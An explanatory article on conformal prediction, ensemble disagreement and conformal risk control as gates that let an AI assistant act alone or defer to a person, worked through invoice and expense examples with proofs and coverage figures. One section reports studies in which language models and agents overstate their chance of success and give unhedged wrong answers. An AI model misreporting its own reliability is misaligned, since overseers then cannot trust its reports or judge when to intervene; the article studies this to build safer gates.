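# Conformal prediction and ensemble disagreement as limits on when an AI system may act alone

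## How an uncertainty score becomes a decision to act or ask

Conformal prediction and ensemble disagreement are statistical methods for judging how much to trust a single output from a machine-learning model. Conformal prediction sets a threshold from the model's errors on past cases, and a theorem bounds how often the resulting answers miss the true value. Ensemble disagreement runs several models on the same input and treats a wide spread among their outputs as a warning. Engineers can use either method to decide when an AI system may act without a person's approval.

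A small company might use an AI assistant to read and pay incoming invoices. When an invoice arrives for €4,200, the assistant proposes a transfer to one of the suppliers on file. Before any money moves, separate software gives the proposal a score, with higher scores meaning more doubt. The company has set a threshold of 0.20, so the transfer goes through if the score is 0.12, but at 0.31 it is held and the bookkeeper gets a message asking where the money should go.

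A gate lets a proposed action run if its uncertainty score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise it defers the action, which means the system withholds it and either passes the case to a person, switches to a fallback policy or stops. For an assistant that pays invoices, the gate's value depends on how many wrong payments it defers, since it doesn't improve how the assistant reads invoices. A stricter threshold usually means fewer wrong payments but more interruptions for the bookkeeper, who at the strictest setting has to handle every invoice.

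*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can abstain, distinguishes two reasons to hold a case back, ambiguity and novelty. An invoice is ambiguous if two suppliers have nearly the same name and the model cannot tell them apart. It is novel if it looks like nothing in the training data, perhaps because it is in a language the data did not include. Many classifiers learn only the boundary between classes, not how typical an input is, so their confidence can flag the ambiguous invoice and miss the novel one.

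### Thresholds from past cases

If the company picks 0.20 by feel, it has no guarantee about how often the software will make errors. Conformal prediction derives the threshold from a calibration set, which consists of cases with known answers that the model did not train on. Suppose the company has 500 old invoices for which the bookkeeper confirmed the right supplier. For each invoice, the software computes the right supplier's nonconformity score, a number that is higher when a candidate answer fits the model's prediction less well. One option is to subtract the model's probability for the candidate from one, so a probability of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1. The company then decides how often it can tolerate missing the right supplier, say one time in ten. This rate is the risk budget, usually written α. The software sorts the 500 scores and sets the threshold at a value that about nine in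 ten of them do not exceed.

Say the threshold comes out at 0.8. For each new invoice, the method keeps every supplier whose score is at or below 0.8, and those suppliers form the prediction set. On an invoice headed only "Meridian", the model might give Meridian Print a probability of 0.55 and Meridian Paper 0.40. Both stay in the set, so the assistant has to ask. If the model puts 0.97 on one supplier, the set has a single member and the payment can run. (A set can also come out empty, when no supplier fits well, and that invoice goes to the bookkeeper too.)

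Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer. At 90% coverage, about 900 of the next 1,000 invoices would get a set that includes the right supplier. This is marginal coverage, an average over all cases, which can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 800 of the invoices are domestic and 200 are foreign, and the sets include the right supplier for 760 of the domestic ones and 140 of the foreign ones. Marginal coverage is still 90%, but conditional coverage, which is coverage for a given input or group of inputs, is 95% for domestic invoices and 70% for foreign ones. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a patient who cares whether a test result is reliable in her own case and has little use for its average reliability. Coverage also includes cases where the system asks before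 paying, so it is not the error rate for payments the system makes without asking.

"Coverage" has a second meaning in the technical literature. In work on abstention, such as that of Hendrickx and colleagues, it means the proportion of cases on which the model makes a prediction. "Share acted on" is a clearer name for this. Coverage can be high in one sense and low in the other. If every prediction set lists every supplier on file, coverage is perfect in the conformal sense, but a gate that requires a single candidate would block every payment, so coverage in the abstention sense is zero.

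The conformal guarantee rests on one assumption about the data, exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) informally describes this as a sequence being equally likely to appear in any order. If the 500 old invoices and the new one are exchangeable, the new one's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 501, from lowest to highest. The cases need not be independent. Invoices drawn at random from a fixed pile without replacement are exchangeable, although each draw changes what is left. But if the company takes on a batch of foreign suppliers in January, the new invoices no longer resemble the old ones, and the assumption fails.

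### Several models and two kinds of doubt

An ensemble is a group of models that do the same task. For example, a company might train five networks to match invoices to suppliers. On one invoice all five pick Meridian Print, and on another three pick Meridian Print and two pick Meridian Paper. The spread among the five answers is the ensemble disagreement, and a gate can use it as the score for deciding whether the system acts or asks. Computing this score doesn't require a calibration set, but choosing a sensible threshold may. Agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks, since models trained on the same data can share a mistake.

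People who use ensembles often want to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced by learning more, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness and cannot. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, someone about to flip a coin cannot say whether it will land on heads or tails, and studying past flips will not help. Someone asked whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" may be just as unsure, but can look it up.

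The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not entirely firm. If an invoice gives no supplier address or account number, more training on such invoices will not help, because the document lacks the information. For the model, the uncertainty is therefore aleatoric, yet a phone call to the supplier would resolve it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman similarly note that adding a feature to the data can separate classes that had overlapped. The terms also vary in use. According to the review *Machine Learning* (2025), researchers in the field usually take "epistemic uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about a model's parameters after training, which is narrower than ignorance in general.

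The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty starts to matter once the assistant can wait or ask. If it had to pay every invoice on the spot, it would have to pick the most likely supplier either way, so the distinction might hardly matter. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, recommend abstaining when the uncertainty is aleatoric, and looking up more information or training further when it is epistemic.

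### Why the model's own probability is not enough

A simpler design would skip all this and ask the assistant how sure it is. For that to work, its answers would have to be calibrated: of all the payments it calls 95% certain, 95% should be right. (Calibration in this sense is a property of a model. A calibration set is a collection of data, and a model can have one without being calibrated.)

Ordinary training does not force a language model's stated confidence to match its error rate. The stated confidence is itself generated text, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model picks up the phrases people use when they feel sure, without learning how often such phrases accompany a correct answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests also reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty.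 If "I don't know" scores the same zero as a wrong answer, a model that always guesses will score higher than one that admits uncertainty.

The stages of training that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant seem to make the model's confidence less reliable. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares models before and after those stages on 22,267 factual questions, using the probabilities that the models assign to their own answers. The raw versions made between 38 and 104 high-confidence errors each. In one model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.017 to 0.264 after the later training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they offer the review as an illustration and not a complete survey.

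For systems that act, the most useful score is the chance that a whole task will succeed, but models tend to overestimate it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, and every model overestimated it. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) also found overestimates on longer command-line tasks. On one of these tasks, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A company that switched from one model to the other without changing its threshold for acting alone would therefore get very different results on this task from the same score.

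A threshold can separate the assistant's correct payments from its wrong ones only if the correct ones tend to get higher confidence estimates. If they do, overconfidence is manageable, because a threshold set from past cases can correct for an assistant that says 95% when the truth is 70%. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured both overconfidence and how well estimates separate success from failure. They gave 100 software repair tasks to three leading models of the time, then had each model review its finished repairs and estimate the chance that they worked. The average estimates were 73%, 77% and 61%, against true success rates of 35%, 22% and 27%. A standard statistical correction removed almost all the overconfidence for the first model, GPT-5.2-Codex, but that kind of correction doesn't change the order of the estimates.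 When a successful repair and a failed one were picked at random, the successful one had the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. Kaddour and colleagues warn that accepting work automatically based on such estimates is dangerous.

The wording of an answer is no better as a guide to whether it is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so a rule that let the system act on every unhedged answer would have let all of those errors through. Hedging does carry some information, since hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%).

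### Where the methods come from

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described an optimum rule for trading errors against rejections in pattern recognition. The system rejects a case, meaning it declines to classify it, when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

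In 1998 Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik presented an early form of conformal prediction in *Learning by Transduction*. Their method attached to each prediction a measure of the evidence for it. They explained that a prediction with an "incertitude" of 0.05 is as likely to fail as a £1 ticket is to win £20 in a fair lottery. When they tested the method on telling handwritten 2s from 7s, it made five mistakes in 100 and the standard algorithm made one, so they suggested keeping the standard algorithm's predictions and using the new method only to measure how far to trust them. Conformal prediction is still used this way. In 2002 Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced a version with a separate calibration set, so users don't have to refit the model for every new case. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman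 and their colleagues with the method's later spread in the United States.

In the early 1990s, researchers were already rejecting cases on which several classifiers disagreed. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) introduced the modern form for neural networks, the deep ensemble, in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They train several networks, five by default, on the same data from different random starting points and average the predicted probabilities. They proposed this over the more laborious Bayesian methods of the time largely because it required few changes to normal training. They supported the method with experiments, but it has no equivalent of the conformal guarantee.

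### Proofs and measurements

The evidence on gates comes from proofs and measurements. In a 1996 lecture, reissued as *Machine Learning: Progress and Prospects* (2025), Gammerman said that theory makes it possible to design good systems and experiments make it possible to validate the theory. The coverage theorem is a proof about a procedure, and it holds for any model, even a very bad one, provided that the cases are exchangeable. The bookkeeper cannot learn from it whether next month's invoices will be exchangeable with last year's, or whether the payment on the screen is correct. The company can also run its gate on 1,000 invoices and count the wrong payments. That count requires no theorem, but it describes only the assistant, threshold and invoices tested, and it may no longer hold after the next software update.

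Experiments differ in how closely they resemble real use. Experiments on models are easy to run and can cover thousands of questions with known answers, so they are good for testing whether a score ranks errors above correct answers. But a wrong answer in a test has no consequences, and most of the questions don't depend on earlier answers. Experiments with agents add chains of actions, usually in an artificial environment with a built-in check for success. Experiments with robots add physical consequences, but each trial takes time, so there are usually fewer of them.

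None of these shows what happens after the gate defers. If the bookkeeper approves every held payment without looking, the gate only adds delay, and detecting that requires a study with people. But participants in a study may check more carefully than they would on a busy workday. Real use involves real stakes and the people who normally do the work, but the records are incomplete. A company seldom learns what would have happened if it had let a held payment through, and it may not discover that a completed payment was wrong until a supplier complains.

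## What conformal prediction proves

The company with 500 old invoices used split conformal prediction, the most common version of the method. Its coverage guarantee follows from a short argument about ranks.

### The procedure

Write n for the number of calibration cases and α for the risk budget. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train a model, and choose a nonconformity score based on its predictions.
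2. For each of the n calibration cases, compute the score of the correct answer.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
4. For a new case, compute the score of every possible answer and keep the answers that score at or below the threshold.

The calibration cases have to be separate from the training cases because a model usually fits the cases it trained on better than new ones. Scores from training cases would tend to be too low, and so would the threshold.

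Suppose the company's assistant also files expenses as travel, equipment, software or training. The company has 99 past expenses with confirmed headings and accepts a 10% risk that the set omits the right heading. The score is again one minus the model's probability for the confirmed heading. Since (n + 1)(1 − α) = 100 × 0.9 = 90, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.72, the set includes every heading to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.28. For a laptop bag, the model might give equipment 0.55 and travel 0.31, with the rest split between the other two, so the set contains equipment and travel. For a train ticket, it might give travel 0.96, so the set contains only travel.

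The same steps produce an interval when the prediction is a number. Suppose the assistant estimates the shipping cost of an order before the carrier's bill arrives. The score can be the absolute error, the distance between the estimate and the true cost. If the 90th smallest of 99 past errors is €38, the set contains every amount within €38 of a new estimate, so an estimate of €240 gives an interval from €202 to €278.

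With this score, a parcel going across town gets as wide an interval as a crate going overseas. To let the width vary, Angelopoulos and Bates, in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, divide the error by an estimate of the model's uncertainty. They list the variance of an ensemble's outputs as one such estimate, so conformal prediction can use ensemble disagreement. Suppose the company divides by the standard deviation of the ensemble's estimates, and the 90th smallest score is 2.5. An order with a standard deviation of €6 then gets an interval of €15 either side of the estimate, and one with a standard deviation of €40 gets €100 either side. The guarantee still comes from the calibration set, so it holds even if the ensemble's disagreement is a poor guide to its errors.

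### The rank argument

The right answer is in the prediction set exactly when its score is at or below the threshold, so coverage depends only on where that score ranks among the calibration scores.

Suppose the 99 calibration scores and the score of the right answer in the new case are sorted together from smallest to largest. If the cases are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. The threshold is the 90th smallest calibration score, so the new score is below it exactly when at most 89 calibration scores are smaller than the new score, which means the new score is in one of the first 90 places. The probability that the set contains the right answer is therefore 90/100.

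For any n, the same argument gives a coverage of k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, coverage is at least 1 − α. Rounding up adds less than one, so coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For a 10% risk budget, the upper limit is 91% with 99 calibration cases and 90.1% with 999.

The upper limit applies only if no scores are tied. A model that gave every answer the same score would produce sets containing every answer, so its coverage would be 100%. Adding a tiny random amount to each score breaks the ties. The lower limit of 1 − α holds even with ties.

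The "+ 1" in the formula for k accounts for the new case. With 100 calibration cases and a 10% risk budget, the 90th smallest score would give coverage of 90/101, or about 89.1%, which is slightly too low, so the formula selects the 91st. With the same budget and fewer than nine cases, k is larger than n, so there is no k-th score and the method has to keep every possible answer.

In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), Vovk calls this result "almost obvious" and credits it to the 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer. The proof assumes nothing about the data's distribution except exchangeability.

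### How coverage varies with the calibration set

The 90% is an average over the new cases and the possible calibration sets. A company usually draws one calibration set and keeps the resulting threshold for months. If its 99 past expenses happened to be unusually easy to classify, the threshold will be too low and the company will miss the right heading more than 10% of the time until it recalibrates. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) therefore describes the guarantee as applying to a predictor that has not yet been calibrated. After calibration, the long-run coverage is a fixed number that the company does not know.

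If the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the scores are continuous, the realised coverage varies from one calibration set to another according to a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, whose mean is k/(n + 1). This is because each calibration score has a corresponding fraction of all possible cases that score below it. These n fractions are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the realised coverage is the k-th smallest of them.

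With 99 calibration cases and a 10% risk budget, realised coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about 6% give coverage below 85%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to just under 1 point. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often coverage falls well below the target. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

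Testing the calibrated system adds more noise. If the company calibrates on 99 expenses and then measures coverage on another 100, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points, so a result of 86% would not be good evidence of a fault in the software.

In some fields, 1,000 cases are hard to get. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, give the example of aircraft design, where engineers may want a separate error estimate for each region of the aircraft but have little data for some regions. They argue that average coverage over hypothetical calibration sets is of limited use to someone with one small set, and they propose a guarantee about the coverage of a single calibrated predictor.

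### A guarantee with high confidence

A company can require at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence, meaning that at most 5% of calibration sets would lead to a realised coverage below 90%. Vovk showed that split conformal prediction can meet this requirement if the user calibrates to a stricter level than 90% by choosing a score further up the sorted list.

To find out how much further, consider the score that 90% of all possible cases fall below. The threshold is too low if it is below this score. If the threshold is the r-th smallest of the n calibration scores, it is too low when at least r of them are below the 90% score. Each calibration score has a 0.9 probability of being below it, so the number below it follows a binomial distribution. The company needs the smallest r for which the chance that r or more calibration scores are below it is at most 5%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal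 Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses this rule as a starting point for setting safety margins in teams of robots.

With 99 cases, the rule selects the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. The 94th narrowly fails because it has a 6.1% chance of being too low. Average coverage rises to 95%, so the extra confidence comes with larger sets and more interruptions for the company. With 999 cases, the rule selects roughly the 915th score, and average coverage only has to rise to about 91.5%. The rule needs at least 29 cases to work at these settings.

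Vovk also gives a simpler but much cruder formula, which subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from the risk budget, where n is the number of calibration cases and δ is the accepted chance of a bad calibration set. With δ = 0.05 and 99 cases, it subtracts 0.12, more than the entire budget of 0.1.

The high-confidence guarantee requires independent cases from one distribution and a separate calibration set, whereas the average guarantee requires only exchangeable cases. Full conformal prediction, the older version, has no separate calibration set, and Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a contrived score for which its realised coverage is zero on nearly a fraction α of large data sets. With α = 0.1, almost one company in ten would get prediction sets that never contained the right answer. The average guarantee would still hold because the other companies' sets would nearly always contain it.

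### Poor models and large sets

If a model is poor, the right answers in the calibration set often have high scores. This raises the threshold, so more wrong answers fall below it. Coverage stays at 90% because the sets grow.

In the extreme case, the model might score the four expense headings at random. Every heading, right or wrong, would have the same 90% chance of being in the set. The average set would contain 3.6 of the four headings and would give the bookkeeper almost no information. Similarly, if the shipping estimates were often wrong by €400, the intervals would have to extend about €400 in each direction.

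The choice of score also affects set size, even with the same model. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this choice the most important decision in implementing the method. A score that keeps the average set small may not be best for a gate, which may need sets with exactly one answer. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) introduces a score designed to produce more one-answer sets at the same guaranteed coverage while keeping the average set small.

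### The single-answer gate

The simplest conformal gate acts only when the prediction set contains exactly one answer. If that answer is wrong, the set has missed the right one. Prediction sets miss the right answer in at most a fraction α of cases on average, so the probability that the gate acts and is wrong is also at most α. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) applies this result to software that labels attacks on computer networks and passes uncertain alerts to an analyst.

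The same reasoning applies to a gate on numerical intervals. Suppose the company lets an order through only if the whole interval for its shipping cost is below €300. If shipping such an order costs more than €300, the true cost was outside the interval. The probability that an order goes through and then costs more than €300 to ship is therefore at most 10%.

These bounds limit wrong actions as a share of all cases, including deferred ones. The bookkeeper may care more about selective risk, the share of the assistant's actions that are wrong, which can be much higher. The invented figures below are for 1,000 expenses with a 10% risk budget.

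| Headings in the set | Expenses | Right heading missing | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 400 | 60 | Acts |
| Several | 580 | 20 | Defers |
| None | 20 | 20 | Defers |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | |

Coverage is exactly 90%. The assistant misfiles 60 of the 1,000 expenses, or 6%, which is within the 10% limit. But it files only 400 without asking, so 15% of its actions are wrong. The theorem guarantees only that selective risk is at most α divided by the share of cases acted on, which here is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. With the same α, if a gate acts on 10% of cases or fewer, all its actions could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold.

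The model with random scores comes close to this. With a large calibration set, its prediction sets would contain a single heading for about 36 of every 10,000 expenses, and 27 of those headings would be wrong. The gate would misfile only 0.27% of all expenses, far below the 10% allowed, but three quarters of its actions would be wrong.

When there are only two possible answers, such as "genuine" and "fraudulent", the company can estimate how often one-answer sets are wrong without knowing any of the right answers. An empty set always misses the right answer and a set with both answers never does, so all other misses must come from one-answer sets. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, use this to show that subtracting the share of empty sets from α, then dividing by the share of one-answer sets, gives the error rate among one-answer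 sets. If 1,000 invoices give 40 empty sets and 600 one-answer sets at α = 0.1, the estimate is (100 − 40)/600, or 10%.

The formula is exact for the version of conformal prediction where the system learns the right answer after each case. It is only approximate with a fixed calibration set, because the realised miss rate may differ from α. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues note that earlier papers overlooked this. When there are more than two possible answers, a set with several answers can also miss the right one, so the formula gives an upper limit. For the expenses in the table, it gives (100 − 20)/400, or 20%, while the true figure is 15%.

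The theorem also sets no minimum for how often the gate acts. A gate that defers every case takes no wrong actions, so it stays within any risk budget. Li saw this in one training run, when a conventional classifier met its error target by labelling no alerts. It did not happen again when Li retrained the classifier.

Accepting more risk does not always make the gate act more often. When the score is one minus the model's probability, the gate acts if the highest probability is at or above the cut-off and the second-highest is below it. A larger risk budget raises the cut-off, which can reduce a two-answer set to one answer but can also empty a one-answer set. In a test on predicting whether chemicals biodegrade, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found no setting that gave one-answer sets for more than about 40% of cases, so the gate would have had to defer on at least about 60%.

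Better models can handle many more cases without a person. Li tested the single-answer gate with six language models, three sets of network alerts and four risk budgets, using 200 calibration alerts each time. With a risk budget of 5%, the gate correctly labelled 83.4% of all alerts without an analyst, averaged over the models and data sets. Each data set had only two or three kinds of attack, which probably made single-answer sets easier to get. Li repeated every test with five random splits of the data. In 65 of the 72 combinations of model, data set and budget, the rate of wrong automatic labels stayed within the budget in all five splits. The other seven are consistent with the theorem, which allows individual calibration sets to do worse than the average.

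Li proposes that users set a minimum share of cases the gate must act on, as well as a risk budget. If at most 5% of all cases lead to a wrong action and the gate acts on at least 80% of them, then at most 6.25% of its actions are wrong. The company can check the share acted on without knowing the right answers. If the gate acts on 84% of 1,000 fresh cases from the same distribution, the company can be 95% confident that the long-run share is at least 80%. The 5% limit on wrong actions is an average over calibration sets, so the 95% confidence does not apply to the 6.25% figure.

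## From coverage to a bound on harmful actions

A prediction set that misses the right answer can cause harm only if the system acts. In the table of 1,000 expenses, 40 of the 100 misses were on expenses that the gate deferred, so 40% of the errors the company allowed for were in cases where the assistant did nothing. A miss is also a poor measure of harm. The assistant can identify the right supplier but pay the same invoice twice, or file a phone cable under the wrong heading without harming anyone. Some actions, such as replying to a customer, have no list of possible answers to build a set from. A company can instead calibrate its gate on harm directly.

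### Conformal risk control

The company first has the assistant propose an action in each of n past cases, without running any of them. The bookkeeper marks every proposal as harmful or harmless, including those that a gate would have deferred. For a given threshold, the loss in a case is 1 if the gate would run the action and the action is harmful. Otherwise the loss is 0, even if the gate defers a harmful action. The loss doesn't include the bookkeeper's time. The company decides what counts as harm, and the method can limit only the harms that the bookkeeper recognises while labelling.

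Conformal risk control chooses a threshold so that the expected loss in the next case stays within the risk budget α. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced it as a generalisation of conformal prediction. For a gate, their rule picks the largest threshold that satisfies

(1 + sum of calibration losses) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The 1 in the numerator stands for the new case. Nobody knows yet whether its action is harmful, so the rule assumes the worst.

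Suppose the company has 199 labelled proposals and a risk budget of 5%. The sum of losses plus one can be at most 200 × 0.05 = 10, so the rule allows nine harmful executions in calibration. The company sorts the harmful proposals by score and sets the threshold just below the tenth-lowest. If 24 of the 199 proposals were harmful and the tenth-lowest score was 0.34, the threshold is 0.33 (for scores with two decimals). Perhaps 130 proposals score 0.33 or less, of which nine are harmful and 121 harmless. If nine or fewer of the 199 proposals had been harmful, the gate could run everything. If no threshold satisfies the rule, as happens when the sample is too small for the budget, the gate defers everything.

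The proof resembles the rank argument for coverage. If the bookkeeper had already labelled the new case, the company could have chosen the largest threshold with at most ten harmful executions among all 200 cases. This ideal threshold cannot be lower than the real one, because nine harmful executions among 199 cases can become at most ten when the new case is added. Lowering a threshold never causes a harmful execution, so the new case's loss at the real threshold is no greater than at the ideal one. The ideal threshold doesn't depend on which of the 200 cases is new. If the cases are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 200, so the chance that it is a harmful execution at the ideal threshold, and therefore at the real one, is at most 10/200, or 5%.

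Like coverage, this bound is an average over calibration sets, so an unlucky set can lead to a long-run rate above 5%.

Losses can also differ in size, as long as they have a known maximum, which replaces the 1 in the numerator. Suppose the company caps the loss at €1,000 by sending every payment above that amount to the bookkeeper, and accepts an average loss of €20 per proposal. With 199 past cases for calibration, (1,000 + total loss)/200 must be at most 20, so the proposals the gate lets through in those cases may lose up to €3,000 in total. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example in which missing a stroke on a brain scan has a loss of 100 and missing a normal result has a loss of 0.1.

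### Losses that move both ways

The proof assumes that a stricter gate never does more harm than a looser one. That fails if the company also counts late fees on invoices that wait for the bookkeeper, since a stricter threshold then prevents wrong payments but adds fees. Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed a loss of this kind for which the rule's expected loss comes as close as desired to the maximum possible, whatever the risk budget. Their repair replaces the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but makes the gate very cautious unless the loss nearly always moves in one direction as the threshold tightens.

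*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) uses stability to extend the method to losses that do not move in one direction. It measures stability by leaving out each case in turn, choosing a threshold from the remaining cases, and recording the loss on the case left out. The expected amount by which the average of these losses exceeds the average loss under a threshold chosen from all the cases is β, which is small when no single case has much influence on the threshold. If the threshold chosen from all the cases keeps the expected loss within α, the threshold the company actually uses keeps it within α + β. For losses that do move in one direction, the original rule has no excess, so the bound is α, as in the original guarantee.

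For any loss between 0 and 1 that is zero at the strictest setting, there is a general limit on β, but it is loose. With 1,000 independent cases and 101 candidate thresholds, the limit is about 7.5 percentage points, which is more than many risk budgets. Angelopoulos therefore estimates β by resampling the calibration data, although no proof yet covers that estimate. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) develops a separate extension that is at least as cautious and also covers systems that change how they choose actions.

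### Guarantees with stated confidence

Two methods from 2021 extend the high-confidence guarantee from coverage to risk. They keep the long-run risk at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is again the accepted chance of a bad calibration set. Both still require independent cases from one distribution.

Risk-controlling prediction sets use an upper confidence limit on the true risk at each threshold. The company picks the loosest threshold for which the limit is below α there and at every stricter threshold. Bates and colleagues designed the method for prediction sets, but they show that the argument holds for any risk that moves in one direction as the threshold loosens.

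*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests, for each threshold, the hypothesis that the true harm rate exceeds α. The company rejects the hypothesis, and the threshold passes, if the calibration cases contain so few harmful executions that a harm rate of α would produce so few with probability at most δ. Testing many thresholds usually calls for a correction, because an unsafe one may pass by luck. *Learn then Test* avoids the correction by fixing the order in advance, for example from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure. The company can then choose an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ. This argument holds even if the loss sometimes rises and sometimes falls as the threshold loosens.

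With 199 cases, a budget of 5% and δ = 10%, the company can allow five harmful executions in calibration, compared with nine under conformal risk control. If the true rate were 5%, the binomial probability of seeing five or fewer would be 6.4%, and of seeing six or fewer 12.7%; only the first is below δ. Risk-controlling prediction sets also allow five if the company uses the exact binomial limit, which Bates and colleagues recommend whenever the loss is either 0 or 1.

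The extra confidence reduces automation. In the example, the threshold would drop from just below the tenth-lowest harmful score to just below the sixth-lowest, and the average long-run rate of harmful executions would fall from 5% to 3%. Every harmless payment with a score between the two thresholds would go to the bookkeeper.

### Harm per proposal and harm per action

When the loss counts harmful executions, all of these methods limit harm per proposal, which is the number of harmful executions divided by the number of proposals, including those the gate defers. Selective risk counts only the actions that ran, so the two are linked by an identity:

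harm per proposal = share acted on × selective risk.

As with the single-answer gate, selective risk can be as high as α divided by the share of proposals acted on. If α is 10% and the gate acts on 20% of proposals, that limit is 50%. In the earlier example with 199 proposals, nine harmful executions are 4.5% of all proposals but 6.9% of the 130 actions the gate would run.

Harm per proposal is useful for estimating total damage. If the assistant makes 1,000 proposals a month and the rate is 5%, the company can expect 50 harmful executions. But the rate can fall without the gate becoming safer. Suppose a broken spam filter lets in 1,000 extra junk invoices, and the gate defers them all. Harm per proposal halves, while the number of wrong payments and the selective risk stay the same.

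Selective risk is harder to control because it can rise or fall as the gate loosens. If the lowest-scoring proposal is harmful, the strictest gate that allows any action has a selective risk of 100% on the calibration data. Loosening the gate to allow nine more proposals, all harmless, lowers the risk to 10%.

### Limiting selective risk

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gave an early method for choosing a confidence threshold. The user supplies a trained classifier, labelled cases, a target error rate and a value for δ. The method sorts the cases by the classifier's confidence and runs a binary search for the threshold. At each step it counts the errors among accepted cases and computes an exact binomial upper limit on the true error rate. If the limit is below the target, the method tries a looser threshold next, and otherwise it tries a stricter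 one. For 5,000 cases the search takes 13 steps, so each limit uses a thirteenth of δ.

A test of the method used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a network that classified 93.5% of them correctly. The test set δ to 0.1%. With a target of 1% error, the gate accepted 78.6% of about 5,000 test images, and the network was wrong on 0.92% of those. With a target of 5%, the gate accepted 96%, and the network was wrong on 4.9% of those. If the confidence scores rank cases badly, the method may find no threshold that meets the target. It still returns a threshold and its error limit, so the user has to check that the limit meets the target before relying on the gate.

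*Learn then Test* can also control selective risk, by applying its binomial test only to the cases that the gate accepts. If a gate acts on 20% of 1,000 calibration cases, only 200 of them provide evidence about its selective risk. At very strict thresholds, the gate may accept too few cases to pass any test, which would stop the sequence of tests at once. In an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. A small sample also limits what can be proved when no violations occur. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) gives about 3/n as the 95% upper limit on the violation rate after n independent trials without a violation.

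Another approach restates a limit on selective risk as a limit on an average over all proposals. For a 5% target, each harmful action that runs scores 0.95, each harmless one that runs scores −0.05, and each deferred proposal scores zero. The average score is at or below zero exactly when selective risk is at most 5%, because 19 harmless actions offset one harmful one. *LEC* (2025) uses these scores to choose the loosest threshold that meets a condition on the calibration data, and its guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

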